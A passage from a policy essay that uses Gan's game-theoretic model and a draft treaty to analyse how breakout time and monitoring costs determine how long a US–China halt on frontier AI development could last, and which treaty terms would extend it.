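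| 6.89 months | Gan | Shortest response window at which both sides join and comply | Illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, and a breakout that wins full control |
| 12 to 24 months | Anthropic | How far American models are ahead | Tighter chip controls and less distillation, with no halt |

Part of the difference comes from how each source handles error. Adding a two-month response to Gan's figure gives a breakout time of 8.9 months. If the estimate could be three times too long, as *AI breakout time* allows, a government would have to aim for about 27 months to be sure of getting 8.9. That is within the essay's range of two to three years, although the essay measures the time to reach a danger level and Gan measures the time to reach the leader's level.

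A longer lead alone could not give the United States two years' warning of an open breakout. Under Gan's formula, if China used all its chips and copied nothing, it would catch up within about 22 months however large the American lead, because its growing stock of chips would let it repeat many years of earlier research quickly. To get two years' warning, the United States would need both a lead of many years and more than nine times as much computing power as China.

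In that case, however, it would need only enough time to respond, not two years, because it would know at once that China had expelled the inspectors. The long margin matters for a hidden project, which could run for many months before anyone noticed. A project that started six months behind the leader, with 1% of the leader's computing power, would take about two years to catch up, even if it kept adding chips. A government could therefore reasonably ask for a few months' warning of an open breakout and at least two years' warning of a secret one.

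## Keeping the warning time from shrinking during the halt

A warning time that satisfies both governments on the first day of a halt may be too short two years later, even if neither has trained a better model. Factories keep producing chips, and researchers may find more efficient ways to train. A follower that starts cheating in the third year has the same capability gap to close as one that started on the first day, but can close it faster.

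In Gan's main example, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the halt, so the follower could do its own research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Diffusion does not speed up, because it depends on the size of the gap. In the simple catch-up formula, doubling the follower's own research speed cuts the warning time from 12 months to 8.1, and quadrupling it cuts the warning time to 5.1. Gan's full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months for the same two cases.

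As the warning gets shorter, inspectors have to find violations sooner to deter them, which costs more. The benchmark for the last column of the table is 1.5, the amount each government gains from the halt in Gan's game.

| Month in which cheating begins | Catch-up time | Average time in which inspectors must find a violation | Cost of monitoring to each government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
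| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to the critical window of 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would pay them to do it. Benchmarks would not reveal the problem because they would still show a six-month lead.

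### How far the date can move

Month 18.9 depends on Gan's illustrative inputs. Each row of the table changes only what it names.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both governments would keep the halt |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes one month | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
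| Half-price monitoring and a two-month response | 25.4 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has more chips and gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | 8.0 |
| The same, with 41% from diffusion | 2.5 |
| The leader's breakout time shrinks too, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

In the last row, the follower no longer always has 12 months to respond, because the leader's chips accumulate too. If the leader wins once it has made as much progress as it would in its first 12 months at full speed, the follower's response window shrinks faster than the leader's, and the halt lasts only until month 12.4. If the leader has to reach the top of the capability scale to win, the halt still lasts until month 18.9.

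A halt may also have an earliest workable date. Under the higher risks in the model's own scenario, the leader would at first rather wait than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and Gan finds that the threat becomes credible in month 6.1. Rising monitoring costs then end cooperation in month 10.4.

For a follower that copies nothing, Gan's catch-up formula needs only one extra term to allow for cheating that begins in month d:

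T(d) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

The new term, e^(−γd), halves every 12 months. A follower in roughly China's position, seven months behind with a seventh of the leader's computing power, would need 10.9 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day. Both governments would keep the halt until about month 10, or month 5 if a response took two months.

If the response is immediate, the same formula gives a minimum American lead of 3.5 months at the start of the halt, eight months after one year and 23 months after two. After about 29 months, no lead would be large enough.

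### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A pauses frontier development from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the halt in Gan's main example. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the leader would have about five weeks of warning by the end, according to Gan's equations. But Plan A's two main parties would enter the pause at about the same level, so Gan's equation for equally capable parties fits better. Under that equation, each would have about 16 days of warning if a 12-month lead were decisive.

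However, this would require computing power to grow a thousandfold in five years, and power supplies and factories probably could not keep up. Plan A also puts both governments in charge of new chips, and by 2035 inspectors would have had several years to make monitoring cheaper. In the main example, the catch-up time stays above 6.89 months for all five years only if computing power grows by no more than about twelvefold. Plan A could plausibly meet that condition, but only if the two governments adopt it as a limit.

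### Better training methods

Algorithmic progress also shortens the warning time, and Gan's model does not treat it separately. Such progress matters most for a small hidden project, which may struggle to get more chips but can adopt a better method as soon as it learns of one.

The trend that Scher and colleagues cite, in which the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, comes from a 2024 study. The pace may be faster now that AI systems help with research. Progress is also uneven. The study estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress.

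The table shows what would happen to the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP if this trend continued during a halt. It assumes H100s run at 40% utilisation.

| Years into the halt | Computation that achieves what 10^24 FLOP did at the start | Time this takes on 16 H100s | Time for 1,000 hidden H100s to match a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 40 years |
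| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 20 months | 13 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 weeks | 18 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 week | 2 months |

To keep the limit as strict in practice as at the start, the authority would have to lower it every year. By the fifth year it would be below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft only begins to monitor training. The allowance of 16 undeclared chips would have to fall to one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they think it would be wrong to monitor them.

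One rough way to add this to Gan's model is to treat a tripling of efficiency as a tripling of chips. Chips alone grow fourfold a year in the main example, so effective computing power would grow twelvefold a year and double every 3.3 months. Cooperation would then end in about month 12. This probably overstates the effect, because more efficient training does not speed up every kind of research.

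People disagree about how likely a sudden breakthrough is. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one commenter argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that there have rarely been drastic improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses, and sees no reason to expect more of them under Plan A. That is a fair reading of the record, but even a rare breakthrough could happen during a halt that lasts decades.

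### Capping chip production

In Gan's equations, the warning time shrinks only because chips accumulate. If both governments froze their stocks on the first day, the follower in the main example would need about 15 months to catch up, even five years later. If computing power doubled every year, cooperation would last about three and a half years instead of 19 months. But by the rough method above, if training efficiency kept tripling every year, even a complete freeze on chips would extend cooperation only to about two years.

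The draft treaty lets its governing council, initially the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues want the cap to allow for replacing old chips and a modest expansion. They would ban production only if governments could not track new chips or stop smuggling. They are stricter about the machines that make chips, because a chip is useful for a few years but a factory can keep adding chips for many years. Without strict limits on these machines, a state could join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then leave.

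The United States and Taiwan would lose the most sales, while China would lose its chance to catch up in computing power. China might therefore ask for a larger quota, which would shorten the United States' warning time. Raising China from a seventh to a quarter of American computing power would cut the time it needs to close a seven-month lag from 10.9 months to 8.8.

A cap that limited production but left spare factories standing could also fail, because a state that openly broke the agreement could run them at full capacity.

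Plan A relies less on limiting chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the plan's growing stock of computing power would feed a much faster intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an explosion was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one would make little difference. But the stockpile could make matters much worse if the risk was only 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion.

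In the AI Futures Project discussion, one participant prefers to restrict the chip supply heavily and let algorithmic progress continue at the resulting slower pace, and guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. This approach would at least avoid building up the stockpile that worries Forethought.

### Gathering chips or destroying them

Moving chips to monitored sites slows a secret breakout by leaving fewer chips to hide, and it makes an open breakout easier to stop. It does not make an open breakout take longer, because the state still has the chips. Under the draft treaty, inspectors might have to be able to reach every declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

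Inspections would burden the United States more because it has far more chips. They are most likely to fail at military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there, although such checks are still immature. They also mention a staged timetable, with the largest clusters registered in the first ten days and smaller ones later. This would spread out the inspectors' work but give states more time to hide small clusters.

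Destroying chips lengthens both kinds of breakout. If each side destroyed three-quarters of its chips and made no more, research would run at half its former speed under Gan's square-root rule. A follower that was seven months behind, used all its remaining chips and copied nothing would need about 30 months to catch up instead of 15.

Cuts on this scale have precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But if the United States and China cut by equal percentages, the United States would destroy far more, about 10.8 million H100-equivalents compared with about 1.4 million for China, based on the counts from early 2026. Any chips a state had already hidden would survive and make up a larger share of its remaining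 stock.

If the leader deleted the weights of its best model, it would need longer to reach a danger level, which would reassure the follower, though a single surviving copy would undo that delay. But the follower would have a smaller gap to close, so the leader would get less warning, and it would also have given up a valuable product.

### Restricting research and guarding secrets

The draft treaty would ban or supervise research on more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to train AI outside monitored sites. It would also require states to prohibit anyone from funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could therefore interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Governments did something similar in 1994, when they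 set up a center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

A ban could be valuable even if some researchers evaded it. If it slowed the annual gain in training efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, then in the fifth year of a halt, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about five years to match a frontier run, instead of two months. The ban would probably hurt China more, since Chinese developers have used efficient methods to make up for their shortage of chips. It would be least effective against a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues admit that such work would be hard to detect.

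Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to secrecy, although it also tries to slow algorithmic progress. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists total research transparency among its four principles. Openness makes it harder for one state to gain a secret lead, but it also speeds up diffusion.

A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion proposes instead placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories and banning researchers by law from publishing. Another participant points out that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know about it and could use it in secret. A member of the project adds that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The objection about secret use is strong once such a method exists, but a ban on publication could delay its discovery.

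Better security reduces diffusion. In Gan's full model, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the warning time, while halving diffusion adds almost twice as much. The benefit of halving diffusion shrinks during a halt because the follower's own research becomes much faster. In the simple formula, it adds more than four months on the first day but less than one month after two years. Security therefore helps most early in a halt, and chip limits help most later.

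This security burdens the leader, but it hurts the follower more because the follower can no longer copy as much. A single theft of the leader's best weights would still leave no warning time. Tight security also conflicts with inspections inside AI companies and with Plan A's transparency.

### Data centers that a rival can disable

Because the stock of chips keeps growing under Plan A, the plan lets each government disable the other's chips. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could stop the messages if it found that the United States had broken the deal. Scher and colleagues describe similar options, including switches that permanently shut down a rival's clusters and chips that need several countries' approval to keep working. They leave these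 out of their draft, which includes only minimal methods of deterrence.

If the controls worked, a state that expelled inspectors would lose the use of its declared chips within days and have to rely on hidden ones, so growth in the declared stock would no longer shorten the warning time. These controls are the most effective of the proposed terms against an open breakout, but they would do little against a secret one.

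The United States would put more at risk because it has more chips and more businesses that depend on them. The arrangement could fail if a state learned to fake the messages or remove the locks. A government might also threaten to switch off its rival's data centers during an unrelated dispute. The threat of retaliation should discourage this, but it might also make a government hesitate to respond to a real violation.

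*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, objects that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's computing power but includes almost no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap in a long halt, because the two governments would have to keep revising limits as chips and methods changed.

### Tolerating a shorter warning

Some terms let the halt survive a shorter breakout time but do not change the breakout time itself. One such term requires faster detection as time passes. Suppose the treaty instead gives inspectors a fixed deadline of one year, which matches the 12-month warning at the start. If the follower begins cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower had already caught up 8.61 months after it began cheating. A deadline tied to the latest breakout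 estimate would avoid this. Both sides would pay for more inspections, and the side with more sites would face more intrusion. This approach fails once faster detection costs more than the halt is worth, which happens after month 18.9 in Gan's example.

A scheduled restart protects the last months of a halt. In Gan's main example, a halt of just under 26 months would be safe throughout. Monitoring would deter cheating until month 18.9, and after that the follower would not have enough time to catch up before the halt ended. With a two-month response, the longest safe halt would be just under 20 months.

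A fixed restart date favours the leader, which resumes from a stronger position, and doesn't ensure that development will be safe by then. Finke warns that companies confident of a restart would use the wait to prepare, and interest groups would lobby governments over whether to extend the halt. Finke therefore recommends using the fixed period to set up an organisation that decides what conditions development must meet before it resumes.

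A third possibility is for both sides to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month halt, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan then applies the same cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game. This makes cooperation more valuable, so the governments would pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the halt lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

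Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, so the follower would have to do more to comply. The benefit remains as long as checking this research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. Inspectors might not be able to keep the increase that small, since work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. The result also depends on applying a simulated improvement to a risk that Gan chose for illustration.

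### Notice before leaving

A notice period gives the other parties time to prepare for an open withdrawal. Finke chose four months, the record time for building a frontier data center, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that already had the chips for the largest permitted training run. Four months is shorter than the notice periods in most international agreements (28th percentile of 86).

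This reasoning depends on a training limit high enough to require a frontier-size data center. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could finish the largest permitted run in a month on 1,000 H100s, and preparing a building for those chips would take much less time. Finke notes that the four months would be too long if construction became faster, and that the calculation assumes members cannot predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power.

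The 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft serve a different aim, because a departing state would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A major power is unlikely to accept that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

A long notice period helps a state that fears its partner will leave, but a state more worried about outsiders is better off with a short one. For a halt between the United States and China, 12 months is the better starting point because the main danger to each country comes from the other.

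### A schedule for reviewing the terms

The draft treaty calls for a review conference every three years. In Gan's main example, the first would come 17 months after the governments stopped finding the halt worthwhile. The treaty's technical body can test newly trained models and propose changes between conferences, which is closer to what a halt would need. The schedule below builds on the draft's 90-day register, and the other intervals and triggers are suggestions.

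| What to measure | How often | Reading that calls for a change | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips on each side | Every 90 days | The stock has grown by half since the last breakout estimate | Recalculate, and cap production if the margin is too small |
| Chips that each side might be hiding | Every six months, and after any discovery | The high estimate is enough to reach the finish line within the response window | Widen searches and offer more to whistleblowers |
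| Training efficiency | Every three months | New models match older ones that took twice the computation | Halve the training limits and the undeclared chip allowance |
| Time to detect and respond | Every year, in a joint exercise | The total is within two months of either side's shortest breakout time | Speed up inspections and decisions, or bring the restart forward |
| Security of the best weights | Continuously | Credible evidence of theft | Assume that the thief has caught up, and time its path to a danger level |

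If the two-thirds trend continued, efficiency would double about every eight months, so the authority would have to lower the training limits more than once a year. A state preparing to cheat could veto every change.

The treaty could avoid this by making stricter terms the default. For example, the training limit could fall by two-thirds each year unless both governments agreed that tests showed slower progress. If a government then refused to cooperate, the stricter limit would remain in force.
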